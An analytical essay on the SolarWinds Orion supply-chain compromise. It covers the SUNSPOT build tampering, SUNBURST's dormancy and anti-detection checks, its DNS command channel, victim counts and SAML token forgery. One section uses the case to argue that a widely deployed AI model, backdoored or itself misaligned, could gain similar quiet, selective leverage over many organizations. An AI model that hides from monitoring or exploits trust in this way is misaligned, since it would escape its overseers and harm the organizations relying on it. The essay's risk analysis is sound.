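# The SolarWinds compromise as a precedent for leverage through a trusted vendor

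## What happened, and what the case is used to argue

The SolarWinds compromise was an espionage operation that became public in December 2020. Officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for running computer networks. They altered updates to the company's Orion product to include a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in remotely. SolarWinds published the updates under its own name, and customers including US government agencies installed them. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its targets by first altering a product or service they already trust. SolarWinds was a trusted vendor, which here means a supplier whose customers install its software and give it privileges without inspecting each new version.

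### Why a monitoring product holds so many keys

Large organizations use Orion to monitor thousands of devices for failures. It shows readings from routers, servers and applications on one screen, and it can also change the settings of network equipment. Orion can only report on devices it can reach, so its server sits inside the network, behind the firewall, with access to nearly everything. The server also stores logins, because many devices require one before they release detailed readings or accept a new configuration.

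Two years before the attack became public, Atredis' *Fun with SolarWinds Orion Cryptography* (2018) described where Orion stored its logins for other systems. Orion kept them in its own database, a few in plain text and most encrypted with a key kept on the Orion server. An intruder with administrator rights on that server could collect credentials for many other machines. CyberArk, a security firm that sells protection for such accounts, listed Orion's usual connections in *The Anatomy of the SolarWinds Attack Chain*: switches, routers, firewalls, storage, and Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing who may log in to what.

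Network monitoring requires some of this exposure, but the rest was a choice. Administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could see everything it had to monitor, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. But many products ask for more privilege than they need when a customer installs them, and customers often accept the default without looking further, according to CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021). In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' chief executive told the Senate intelligence committee that Orion could run without an internet connection and that the backdoor could not. He had an obvious interest in drawing attention to how customers set up their servers,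 but CISA also advised owners who were rebuilding to block traffic between Orion machines and the public internet.

### Updates, build systems and signatures

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A vendor's build system, a set of machines, converts that code into the finished program sent to customers, whose files a computer can run but few people could usefully read. The vendor then signs the files and posts them for download. Customers' own administrators downloaded the Orion packages from SolarWinds' website and installed them, as the security firm FireEye described in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

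Code signing lets a customer accept such a file without knowing what is in it. The signer uses a secret key to compute a mark from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the mark, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed since. An outside body, called a certification authority, confirms which company the key belongs to. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin for the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code since the signing and that the named signer controlled it at that moment. Neither fact makes the code safe, and the bulletin listed the signing of malicious code among the threats to the system two and a half years before the SolarWinds compromise became public.

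The intruders planted a program on SolarWinds' build system that inserted a backdoor, SUNBURST, into Orion while it was being built. Investigators later named the program SUNSPOT. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, so a customer who checked one of these files would have found a valid signature. In *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described malware that enters before signing as gaining "a presumption of trustworthiness". ODNI also classifies the SolarWinds case as modified source code, which is slightly imprecise. SolarWinds found that the intruders had left its source code repository alone and had altered the product only in the automated build environment. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who read every line in the repository would have found nothing wrong.

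Customers constantly hear that they should install updates without delay, because updates close security flaws and the release of a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The pressure has grown since 2020. In June 2026, CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix, disable or take offline systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers now use AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, Reuters).

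A tampered update exposes the customers who install updates promptly. Organizations that downloaded the altered Orion but never installed it were safe from the backdoor. CISA briefly suspended the usual rule of updating promptly when it issued *ED 21-01*, the emergency directive of December 2020, which required agencies to wait for its guidance before reinstalling Orion with any patch from the vendor. Yet CISA's instructions for rebuilt servers recommended installing every Orion update within 48 hours of release. That is probably still the right advice, because flaws that vendors fix are far more common than updates that spies have altered, but it leaves customers about as dependent on the vendor's build system as they were before.

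### The course of the operation

- About January 2019: the intruders were inside SolarWinds' network. SolarWinds could not establish exactly when or how they got in.
- October 2019: they ran a test, inserting code into an Orion build to see whether they could. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called this a "dry run" in GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021).
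- 20 February 2020: they began inserting the real backdoor, by the chronology in SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*.
- March to June 2020: SolarWinds released the tampered updates. In June the intruders removed their code from the build environment.
- 13 December 2020: FireEye, which had found intruders in its own systems, published its discovery. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion machines the same day.
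- 15 April 2021: the US government formally named the SVR as the perpetrator.

The estimated date of the first intrusion moved earlier as the investigation went on. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and some official summaries still use that date. By May 2021 the company had evidence that intruders had been working in its systems for at least nine months before the October 2019 test, which means they had arrived by January 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) later repeated the January date, citing SolarWinds' chief executive. On the revised dates, the intruders spent about thirteen months inside the company before they put a working backdoor into its product, and almost two years passed between their arrival and the public disclosure of the compromise.

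Identifying the attackers took longer than discovering the compromise. FireEye at first gave the group only a tracking label, UNC2452, and in February 2021 Ramakrishna told the Senate that the methods looked like those of a state but that SolarWinds could not say which one. The US government named the SVR, which security firms also call APT29 or Cozy Bear, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), which stated that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding. Britain made the same attribution the same month as the US, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The White House published the conclusion without the intelligence behind it, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust, though FireEye came to the same view and merged its UNC2452 file into APT29 in 2022. When the case is used as a precedent,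 the exact agency matters less than the kind of adversary, and investigators agree that this one was patient, well funded, and able to choose its moment.

The affair's name also slightly overstates Orion's role. The same SVR officers guessed passwords, stole login tokens and went through cloud resellers, and some of their victims did not use Orion. Ramakrishna called SolarWinds only one of many routes, "and perhaps not the largest one". Two months later CISA concluded that the officers had reached most victims through Orion and a limited number by other techniques. CISA's account deserves more weight because it came later and CISA had less to gain from its answer. Still, not everything the SVR obtained in 2020 is evidence of what an intruder can gain through one vendor.

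### Leverage, reach and active use

The SolarWinds compromise gave the intruders leverage, which is access to, or influence over, many organizations through control of one supplier. Press coverage often confused two measures of leverage. Reach is the number of organizations that received the tampered product. Active use is the intruders' hands-on work inside an organization. SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the product and that fewer than 100 were actually hacked through the SUNBURST backdoor. It complained, fairly, that journalists kept quoting the larger figure as the number of customers hacked.

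A dormant backdoor in an organization gives an adversary an option there even if the adversary never uses it, so counting only active use would be a mistake. The White House was referring to this kind of option when it said the SVR had the ability to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems (a count of machines, so not comparable with the 18,000 customers). The disruption remained hypothetical, and GAO described the primary purpose as espionage. But the capacity was real, since FireEye found that SUNBURST could run files, restart a machine and switch off system services on command. The value of such an unused option depends on how long it would have lasted once the intruders started using it openly, which the SVR never tested.

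### The argument in four steps

People who worry about AI systems draw on cases like this one for an argument that runs as follows.

1. Many organizations trust one supplier.
2. Whoever controls the supplier inherits that trust.
3. An intelligent adversary can use the trust selectively and quietly.
4. A widely embedded AI model could therefore give similar leverage to whoever controls it, or to the model itself if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer and users did not intend.

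The easiest claim to support is that many organizations trust one supplier. Evidence for it includes download records and GAO's finding that federal agencies widely used Orion to monitor and manage their networks. Accidental outages of widely used products also show how many organizations stop working when one supplier does. Formal network models can estimate how much worse concentration makes a single failure. A customer list alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a product with few privileges on ten thousand networks may offer an intruder less than one with many privileges on a hundred.

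Forensic reports on the malicious code are the best evidence on whether an attacker who controls a supplier inherits its customers' trust, and attacks through other vendors show whether SolarWinds was an exception. Even the SolarWinds evidence supports the inheritance claim only with some qualification. Ramakrishna pointed out that after opening a backdoor, the intruders still had to get past the customer's firewalls and other defences. They started from a machine with unusually good access, which was a large advantage but did not by itself give them control of the organization.

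SolarWinds is most distinctive as evidence that an attacker can use access through a trusted vendor selectively and quietly. Network records can show which of the many infected machines the intruders chose to pursue, and the official inquiries can show why so few people noticed. Other supply-chain attacks went very differently. In 2017 Russian hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax software, and it spread far beyond Ukraine and disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare, according to CISA. Accidental outages provide no evidence about selective use, because nobody chooses whom they affect. Models of when an adversary should use a secret advantage and when it should wait are more relevant. The record also has a gap that forensic work cannot close, because every known case is one that somebody eventually caught. The known cases therefore probably understate how quiet the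 best operations are, and they are little guide to how often anyone attempts them.

The step from SolarWinds to AI is the most important part of the argument, and the part that SolarWinds supports least directly. The evidence for it has to come mainly from experiments, along with incidents in which AI models acted against their users' or developers' intentions and facts about what access organizations actually give them. The step contains two claims, the second harder to support than the first. The first is that a person or a state controls the model, perhaps through planted behaviour, which someone has deliberately trained into it and hidden from its users. This is close to what the SVR did, except that the tampering happens in the training process instead of the build system. The second is that the model is itself the adversary, which has no counterpart in the SolarWinds case. Orion had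 no aims, and SUNBURST took its instructions from a command server, a computer run by the intruders. Officers in Russia picked the targets and had the patience to carry out the operation. A misaligned model would have to do both itself, and its copies in separate organizations would need some way of working toward a common end without anyone to direct them.

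## Evidence from the malicious code: how a signed update was altered and kept quiet

Several security firms and a US national laboratory have analyzed SUNBURST, the backdoor that customers received, and their accounts agree closely. SUNSPOT, the malware that inserted it, has had less outside scrutiny because few people examined the build server it ran on.

### How SUNSPOT altered the build

The main account is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of a SolarWinds build server by a security firm that was helping the company investigate. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did, under a name that resembled part of Windows. Once a second it looked for the standard Microsoft tool that compiles source code, or converts it into a finished program. If the tool was working on Orion, SUNSPOT went through four steps:

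1. It checked that one particular source file matched the version the intruders expected, and that their replacement for it was undamaged.
2. It saved a copy of the original and put the replacement, which contained SUNBURST, in its place before the tool could read the file.
3. It waited while the tool compiled the replacement along with the rest of Orion.
4. It restored the original and deleted the saved copy.

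SUNSPOT changed only the build server's copy of the source code, and only during a build, so the repository stayed clean. Even on the server, anyone who opened the file after the build would have seen the genuine version. The computer scientist Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that reading source code cannot establish what the finished program contains.

Because SolarWinds signed Orion after compiling it, the intruders never had to steal the signing key or forge a signature.

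ReversingLabs, a firm that sells tools for inspecting software, had reached a compatible conclusion in December 2020 using only files that customers had received. SolarWinds' system signed the first backdoored file within a minute of compiling it, and the time on the signature came from an outside server the intruders could not adjust. ReversingLabs argued that a minute was too short to replace the finished file and make all its internal dates match, so the malicious code must have been in the source beforehand. A program as quick as SUNSPOT might have done it in time, which weakens the argument, but the conclusion was right. ReversingLabs could not tell from the dates whether the intruders had altered the repository or only the build machine. CrowdStrike answered that question a month later through its work on the server.

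Most of SUNSPOT's safeguards hid it from SolarWinds' own developers. A failed build would have led them to look for the cause, so SUNSPOT left the file alone if either check in the first step failed. The intruders also switched off compiler warnings around the lines they had added. They built in a signal that let SUNSPOT finish any swap in progress before it quit, since stopping halfway could have left Orion's source code broken.

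This caution made the tool fragile. If a SolarWinds programmer had made an ordinary edit to that file, the check would have failed, and Orion would have shipped without the malicious code until the intruders prepared a new replacement file. They evidently preferred leaving an update uninfected to risking a broken build.

The intruders did less to hide SUNSPOT from security software than from developers. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that a detection model the company had shipped in September 2019, about five months before SUNSPOT was apparently created, flagged the file with high confidence when CrowdStrike later tested it. CrowdStrike was testing its own product after the fact, and the product would have helped only if SolarWinds had run it on its build servers. Still, the result is some evidence that SUNSPOT could be detected, even though it was well hidden from developers.

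SolarWinds warned that other software companies probably used a similar build process (Krebs on Security, 2021). The company had an interest in saying so, but CrowdStrike's description supports the claim. The compiling tool is a standard Microsoft product, and only the choice of file and the code inserted into it were specific to Orion.

### The test of October 2019

ReversingLabs found the test insertion in an Orion file compiled on 10 October 2019. The insertion was an empty section of code with the name that SUNBURST would later use. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike traced another fragment to 12 September and explained in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that it only checked whether the computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor. The test insertions continued through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*.

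After SolarWinds sent the October version to customers, the intruders could see that their code had gone through compilation, signing and delivery without anyone raising an alarm. The test carried little risk, because a developer who found the empty section would probably have taken it for a colleague's leftover code.

SolarWinds says the real insertions began on a date more than four months after the October file. ReversingLabs thought the intruders started planning the real backdoor only once the test had worked, which would explain the gap, but the files do not show when anyone began writing SUNBURST.

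### Hiding inside Orion

The SUNBURST backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. The intruders needed only a few more lines to start it, which they added to an existing Orion routine that takes inventory in the background. Orion runs this routine repeatedly, so the backdoor restarted regularly. It ran alongside the routine without disrupting Orion's normal work, so administrators would have had no slowdown or crash to investigate.

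The intruders also imitated SolarWinds' programmers. ReversingLabs found that they borrowed names from real parts of Orion and wrote their own version of a function that gives each user an identifier. They must have known the product well. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that they had moved files that the company believed contained Orion source code, though it could not recover their contents.

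ReversingLabs thought the imitation was meant to get past the developers' review. That made sense in December 2020, but SUNBURST was later found never to have been in the repository, so the developers would have had little to review. The disguise may have been a precaution in case someone looked at the server during a build. It would also have helped hide the code from anyone who studied the finished product, since analysts can decompile an Orion file into fairly readable code.

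Security teams search files for suspicious phrases, so the intruders scrambled such phrases in their code. This hid the phrases from automatic searches but weakened another part of the disguise, because scrambled text looks odd to a person reading the code. The intruders accepted that risk, probably because they expected far more machines than people to examine the file.

### What SUNBURST checked before it ran

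After a customer installed the update, SUNBURST did nothing visible until it had passed a series of checks. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), written for FireEye, describes these checks, as does *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The losses in the last column are inferred from the malware's design, because neither report counts the customers lost at each check.

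| SUNBURST went ahead only if | Whom this probably avoided | Cost to the intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Orion's usual program had loaded it | Analysts running the file by itself | Very little |
| The file had been on the machine for at least 12 to 14 days | Test labs, and administrators watching a new update | About two weeks at every customer |
| The machine belonged to an Active Directory network whose name did not suggest SolarWinds or a test lab | SolarWinds' developers and customers' testers | Customers without such a network, or with an unlucky name |
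| It could look up a SolarWinds internet address | Staff on isolated networks, where a strange lookup stands out | Very little, since it could not have contacted the intruders from there |
| No program or driver from a long list was running | Malware analysts and some security products | Customers who kept those products running |

A customer who tested the update in a lab for several days before trusting it would have seen Orion behave normally, because SUNBURST stayed dormant at first. That delay would be a problem for a criminal who needed money before somebody noticed, but it mattered much less to intelligence officers who had already spent over a year inside SolarWinds.

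Several of the checks suggest that the intruders feared SolarWinds more than its customers. Eckels and colleagues suspected that a list of forbidden network names came from SolarWinds' internal systems. Sophos' *How Sunburst malware does defense evasion* reports that the backdoor also stopped if SolarWinds' internet address led to a machine on the local network, as it might inside the company. Pearce's list of programs that made SUNBURST quit includes SolarWinds' diagnostic tool. SolarWinds' developers knew what Orion's traffic should look like, and they could have stopped the operation by withdrawing the update.

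The list of software that SUNBURST avoided has more than a hundred entries. Most are malware analysis tools, which plenty of other malware also avoids. Pearce found it more unusual that SUNBURST also quit when it found certain products that companies install to monitor their own machines. Eckels and colleagues note that it would try again later, so these products protected a customer only while they were running.

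For another group of security products, SUNBURST instead changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next reboot. It recorded the change and then treated the products as disabled without checking, so a product that survived the change could still have been monitoring the system when the backdoor became active. This was a surprising gap for such careful intruders, and it may show that they valued access to those customers enough to risk detection.

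The names on the list were scrambled so that SUNBURST could check for a match instantly, but people could recover the originals only by trying huge numbers of guesses. This gave the intruders very little protection. On 18 December 2020 Microsoft still did not know which network names SUNBURST avoided, but by 24 December volunteers with enough computing power had worked out every entry.

Customers with the most careful monitoring were probably among the more interesting targets, so skipping some of them was a real loss. The intruders could accept it because Orion gave them many other openings, a surplus that an attacker who breaks into organizations one at a time does not have. The intruders went on to hack only a tiny fraction of the customers who downloaded the tampered product, so they could have skipped most of those customers out of caution and still had more openings than they used.

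### First contact and the three modes

To reach a server by name, a computer first requests its numerical address from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. SUNBURST used these routine requests for its first contact with the intruders. It generated a random-looking name under a domain they owned and requested its address. The name contained an identifier for the machine and the encoded name of the organization's network. The customer's own DNS equipment then passed the request to the intruders' first command server, so firewall staff looking for a direct connection to a suspicious machine would have found none at this stage.

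The server answered with what looked like an ordinary address. SUNBURST never tried to visit it. Instead it compared the address with a built-in list of ranges, each of which stood for an instruction, and went into one of three modes:

- **Passive.** SUNBURST kept checking in and did nothing else. Every copy began this way.
- **Active.** It prepared to contact a second command server, whose name came in a later reply, and to take detailed orders from there. The intruders could also return an active copy to passive mode.
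- **Disabled.** It recorded in one of Orion's settings files that it should not run again, and stopped.

The intruders therefore chose their targets after the update was delivered and did not need to know in advance who would install it. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm that blocked an attempted intrusion on one of its own Orion servers, likewise reported that the intruders learned an organization's identity from the first contact and then decided whether to go further.

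Sorting victims this way was slow, since SUNBURST could wait up to nine hours between requests. It also left evidence in DNS logs, because each early request contained an encoded version of the organization's name. Investigators could later decode these names to get a partial list of the organizations where the backdoor had become active. Using separate second servers limited the damage from discovery, because a defender who found one would not automatically learn about the rest.

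Eckels and colleagues reported that the intruders switched off the backdoor at most organizations they did not want to target. This is the clearest case of the intruders deliberately giving up leverage. Every customer had received the same few versions of the file, so the discovery of a dormant copy at one organization could expose the operation at all the others. An attacker with a different way into each organization would not face that problem.

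The off switch was less permanent than the intruders probably wanted. Pearce pointed out that SUNBURST could start making contact again if a later Orion patch overwrote the settings file. Whoever controlled the domain could also trigger the switch, and defenders later did so.

### After activation

An active copy of SUNBURST hid its messages in traffic that resembled the Orion usage reports customers' servers already sent to SolarWinds. Some entries carried stolen information and others were filler. The intruders' commands came back in replies that looked like routine technical data. The disguise was meant to fool staff who monitor network traffic, but it slowed communication because SUNBURST waited at least a minute between contacts, and usually longer.

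The backdoor accepted fewer than twenty commands. Microsoft called it "very standard" at its core, and Pearce judged its features limited. Both descriptions are fair, but one command could run any file the intruders sent, which was enough to let them bring in more capable tools. Pearce concluded that SUNBURST was meant to survey a machine and then either fetch something else or go quiet.

The intruders were especially careful when switching to those later tools. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) describes how SUNBURST configured an unrelated part of Windows to start the next program, then erased that change. A defender who found the second program and tried to trace what had launched it would not have been led back to Orion. Microsoft inferred that the intruders considered the backdoor too valuable to lose along with a replaceable tool. That explanation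 seems right to me, since there is little other reason for such a roundabout design.

The attackers also prepared the later tools separately for each machine, with different file names, settings and server addresses. Security firms normally share such details to help one another, but here details from one victim were useless to the next, or even to another machine in the same building. Microsoft had rarely seen an adversary go to this much trouble. This was also the hardest part of the operation to scale, because one altered update reached thousands of customers but every active intrusion needed fresh preparation by hand.

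The first tampered update went out in late March, and its malicious code stayed dormant for two weeks. Microsoft estimated that choosing victims and preparing tools took about a month, so hands-on work probably began in May. In June the intruders removed SUNSPOT's insertions from the build, so new Orion releases stopped adding victims. Microsoft suggested that the intruders had enough interesting targets by then. They may also have wanted to leave before a developer noticed something, and the files contain no evidence favouring either explanation.

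### What the files establish and what analysts inferred

The code is strong evidence of capability. Anyone with a copy of SUNBURST can confirm that it waits, checks for security tools and has an off switch, and several independent teams have done so. The evidence on SUNSPOT depends more on CrowdStrike, which was working for SolarWinds, though the files that customers received are consistent with the firm's account.

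An outside server confirmed that the first backdoored file was signed on 24 March 2020. SUNSPOT's apparent creation date, 20 February, is less certain because it comes from a field that the malware's makers could have changed. CrowdStrike doubted that they had, because the date fits the rest of the timeline. But Microsoft found that the same intruders had falsified dates on some of their later tools, a few of which were on victims' machines before their stated creation dates. SolarWinds also gives 20 February as the start of the insertions, but may have taken the date from the same file. The exact day matters little, because it falls between the October test and the March signing.

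The intruders' intent is more open to interpretation. Pearce inferred from the emphasis on stealth that they hoped to keep the backdoor for a long time. That is plausible for the organizations they cared about, but they also disabled most copies and stopped making new ones after a few months. They may have wanted long-term access to a few organizations and used the backdoor as a way in, which would fit the evidence better.

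The files are poor evidence of how many people were involved. CrowdStrike thought the intruders had probably cleaned SUNBURST's source before loading it into SUNSPOT, because it had no programmers' comments and only generic names. Cleaning would have removed traces that might have shown how many people wrote it. A program of 4,000 lines does not need a large team. The intruders' study of Orion, the separate servers and the custom tools for each machine suggest a sizeable organization, but they do not show how many people it had.

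The code does not show who wrote it, and the attribution to the SVR is based on other evidence. Rapid7 (2021) reported that researchers at the security firm Kaspersky had found features that SUNBURST shared with an older backdoor called Kazuar. Shared features can mean that the same people wrote both programs, but they can also come from copied code or a deliberate false trail.

### The unknown way in

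How the intruders first entered SolarWinds is still unknown. In May 2021 the company said the likely routes were a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, large-scale password guessing, or a trick such as targeted phishing. The only method it ruled out was an attack through a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in 2023. It alleged that intruders connected in January 2019 through the virtual private network (VPN) that staff used for remote access, from a device SolarWinds did not manage. An engineer had warned about this weakness in June 2018, according to CRN's *SEC*. The lawsuit also claimed that the intruders then moved between development areas and disabled antivirus software (Insurance Journal, 2023).

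These allegations do not settle the question. According to the complaint, as quoted by TechTarget, the VPN connection was only the earliest confirmed access, and the intruders might have arrived sooner by other means. The two accounts can also both be true, because someone connecting through the VPN would presumably have needed a login and could have obtained one by guessing a password or tricking an employee.

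The gap limits what the case can show about the difficulty of such attacks. The code shows in detail what skilled intruders could do once they controlled a vendor's build system, but almost nothing about how hard it was to gain that control. Guessing a password would have been much easier than exploiting a rare and expensive software flaw.

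## Evidence from network records and victims: from 18,000 downloads to about 100 intrusions

The intruders had a working backdoor at thousands of organizations but used it at only a small number. Estimates of that number come from SolarWinds' download records, DNS logs, and investigations inside the victims' networks.

### Where the counts come from

The day after the compromise became public, SolarWinds gave its first figures, telling investors in its *Form 8-K* (2020) that it had more than 300,000 customers. It had written to about 33,000 of them, those with active maintenance contracts for Orion, and believed that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed a tampered version. The company later explained that it had counted downloads, so the figure includes people who never installed the file. Ramakrishna called even the download count a "best estimate" in an interview that WHYY published.

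At a White House briefing in February 2021, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies "as of today" (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). In May, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked.

| Count | What it covers | Basis | How to read it |
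|---|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | Orion customers with maintenance contracts | SolarWinds' customer list | The pool of likely recipients |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded a tampered version | SolarWinds' download records | Upper bound on reach |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers whom the intruders hacked through SUNBURST | A sample of DNS data | An estimate, offered as an upper bound |
| 9 agencies and about 100 companies | Federal agencies and private companies that the intruders got into | Government investigation up to 17 February 2021 | Lower bound, because Neuberger warned that more victims might turn up |

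The number of working backdoors must have been below 18,000. SolarWinds named two groups of downloaders whom the intruders could not have reached: those who never installed the update, and those who installed it on a server without internet access. It did not give the size of either group. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reported that there were "many" such customers, but SolarWinds did not claim this in its own statement.

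The figure of fewer than 100 is also uncertain, because SolarWinds estimated it from a sample of DNS data rather than by inspecting customers' servers. From the data, it found that only a very small share of the internet-connected servers had been in contact with the intruders. It must have meant contact beyond the first automatic check-in, which every working copy made. SolarWinds did not give the sample size or a margin of error, and it had an obvious interest in a low number. Early in 2021, SecurityWeek's *CISA Says Many Victims of SolarWinds Hackers Had No Direct Link* still reported that a few hundred organizations had received further malware.

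SolarWinds's estimate was consistent with the government's, as the company pointed out, but the two figures cover different groups. SolarWinds counted only its customers hacked through SUNBURST, anywhere in the world. Neuberger counted US federal agencies and companies and did not say how the intruders had entered each one, so her count may include victims who never ran Orion. Her count leaves out state and local governments and foreign public bodies, some of which the intruders also singled out.

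### One intrusion per 180 downloads

If there were 18,000 downloads and 100 intrusions, the intruders used one download in 180, or a little over half a percent. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. If only half of the downloads led to a working backdoor, the intruders used about one backdoor in 90. If they hacked only 50 customers, they used one download in 360.

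Netresec, a company that makes tools for analysing network traffic, separately estimated in *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* that about 99.5 percent of installed backdoors never got past the first stage. If each of the 18,000 downloads had produced one working backdoor, the other 0.5 percent would come to 90. This is close to the previous estimate, but both depend on DNS data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. The intruders probably used about one percent of the access they had, or less.

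The reason the share was so small is less certain. The usual explanation is that the intruders were selective, and the DNS records support it. But each active intrusion took custom tools and hours of skilled work, so the SVR may not have had enough people for more. The ratio is consistent with both explanations. If staffing was the limit, an adversary with more staff could have exploited far more of the 18,000 downloads.

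### What the DNS records revealed

SUNBURST sent its first messages as DNS lookups. Some of the internet providers and security companies that handle such lookups keep copies, so traces survived in logs that the intruders could not reach. After December 2020, volunteers pooled the records they had. The largest public collection that Netresec knew of held more than 35,000 names that SUNBURST had looked up. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* explains that the lookups carried the encoded name of the organization's network and a list of the security products that the backdoor had found.

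One company's lookups, which someone posted on SolarWinds' customer forum, show how the intruders dropped a victim. Just after midnight on 4 July 2020, the backdoor sent the network's name. An hour later, it reported that a particular security product was running. It then checked in about once a day without sending anything new, and on 7 July the intruders' server sent it a command to stop.

Netresec also found a way to identify the organizations the intruders had targeted. Once the server had marked a copy of SUNBURST for the next stage, the copy changed a single bit in its later lookups. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* describes how anyone with a log of those lookups could decode them to identify the chosen networks. In the public data, the earliest lookup with the changed bit dates from 14 May 2020 and the last from 29 September. The May date fits Microsoft's estimate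 of when the intruders began hands-on work, which Microsoft had reached by other means.

By late January 2021 Netresec had a list of 23 networks. Two belonged to the network equipment maker Cisco, and others to security companies, a county in Arizona, a Virginia state agency and what appears to be a European Union body. Netresec marked nine of the 23 as confirmed.

One entry was a West Virginia maker of windows and doors whose internal network was called "WincoreWindows". The intruders marked it for the next stage on 26 May, four days after its backdoor had reported on security products. Netresec concluded that they had mistaken it for Microsoft. Four weeks later they chose a network whose name ended in "msft", Microsoft's stock ticker. The first signal in the data came from a network called "nsanet", which Netresec notes was not the National Security Agency, and which may have been the same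 kind of mistake.

These errors show how little the intruders knew when they chose their targets. They had a network name, a list of security products, and perhaps the internet address from which the lookup came. SolarWinds believes the intruders had earlier moved a file out of its systems, which may have held customers' names and the internet addresses they used to download software. With such a list the intruders could have recognized a window maker at once, so either they never got it or they did not check it.

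### What the DNS records could not show

A lookup proved only that SUNBURST was running. CISA warned organizations that found such traffic not to conclude that the intruders had used the backdoor. Further replies naming a second command server were a stronger sign, but only of possible activity.

Even organizations on Netresec's list had not necessarily lost anything. The security firms Qualys and Fidelis, both among the confirmed names, told SecurityWeek they had the tampered update because they had been analysing the software. Palo Alto Networks, also on the list, reported blocking the attempt.

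The logs are also incomplete, because they contain only lookups that passed through servers whose operators kept records and shared them. If SolarWinds' estimate is about right, the public data identified perhaps a quarter of the organizations that the intruders attacked through Orion. None of the 23 names is recognizably that of the Treasury, Commerce, Justice or Homeland Security departments, whose email the intruders are known to have read. Netresec could not match a few of the signals to any organization.

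DomainTools, a firm that studies internet addresses, pointed out that the later tools used separate servers for each victim, so investigators could trace little beyond the second stage. Investigators also could not use DNS logs to learn what the intruders read or copied, or to identify victims they had reached without Orion.

A sudden stop in SUNBURST traffic was also ambiguous. CISA told any organization whose traffic had stopped suddenly before 14 December, without action by its own defenders, to assume that the intruders had got in, presumably because intruders who had moved on to better tools no longer needed the backdoor. But the traffic also stopped when the intruders lost interest, as it did at the company on the forum. CISA's rule was sensible for an agency that wanted no victim to relax too early, but using it to count victims would have produced a number much larger than 100.

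### From the Orion server to the email

Inside a chosen organization, the intruders used fairly conventional methods. Microsoft described a "standard playbook" of seeking more privileges, stealing credentials, and moving from machine to machine toward valuable accounts. The intruders brought in parts of Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit that security testers use to imitate attackers, and renamed ordinary Windows administration tools to make their use less noticeable. Microsoft also built a detection for a script that extracted passwords from Orion's own database by exploiting the weakness Atredis had described two years earlier.

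The attackers then moved from the organization's own network into its cloud services, the step that distinguished the operation. Many organizations let staff sign in once and then open their email, shared files and other online services without another password. To make this work, the organization's sign-in server issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is, usually in a format called SAML. The online service checks the signature and lets the user in.

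Once the intruders had administrator rights over Active Directory, they could steal the certificate that the organization used to sign its tokens. They could then forge a token for any employee without knowing the employee's password. The online service accepted the token because its signature was genuine, which was also why customers had accepted the tampered Orion update. In both cases the signature showed which key had been used, but not that the intruders controlled what was signed.

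CISA found that the intruders then made their cloud access more durable by attaching their own credentials to applications the victim had already authorized in Microsoft's cloud. They used those applications to read email and files. This activity left little evidence, and Microsoft's cheaper licences did not log all of it. CISA also believed that in one case the intruders had set up an extra trusted sign-in system, which would let them log in without touching the victim's own network.

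The intruders often chose the mailboxes of important staff, including the people responsible for computer security. CISA therefore advised organizations to discuss the clean-up over separate channels, since the intruders might be reading the defenders' email.

### Why removing Orion no longer removed the intruders

By 15 December 2020, Microsoft and other companies had made the intruders' first domain resolve to an address that caused SUNBURST to shut down. This disabled the dormant copies, but CISA warned that it would not help organizations where the intruders had already moved on to other servers. The intruders could now use stolen passwords, forged tokens and their own cloud credentials, none of which depended on Orion.

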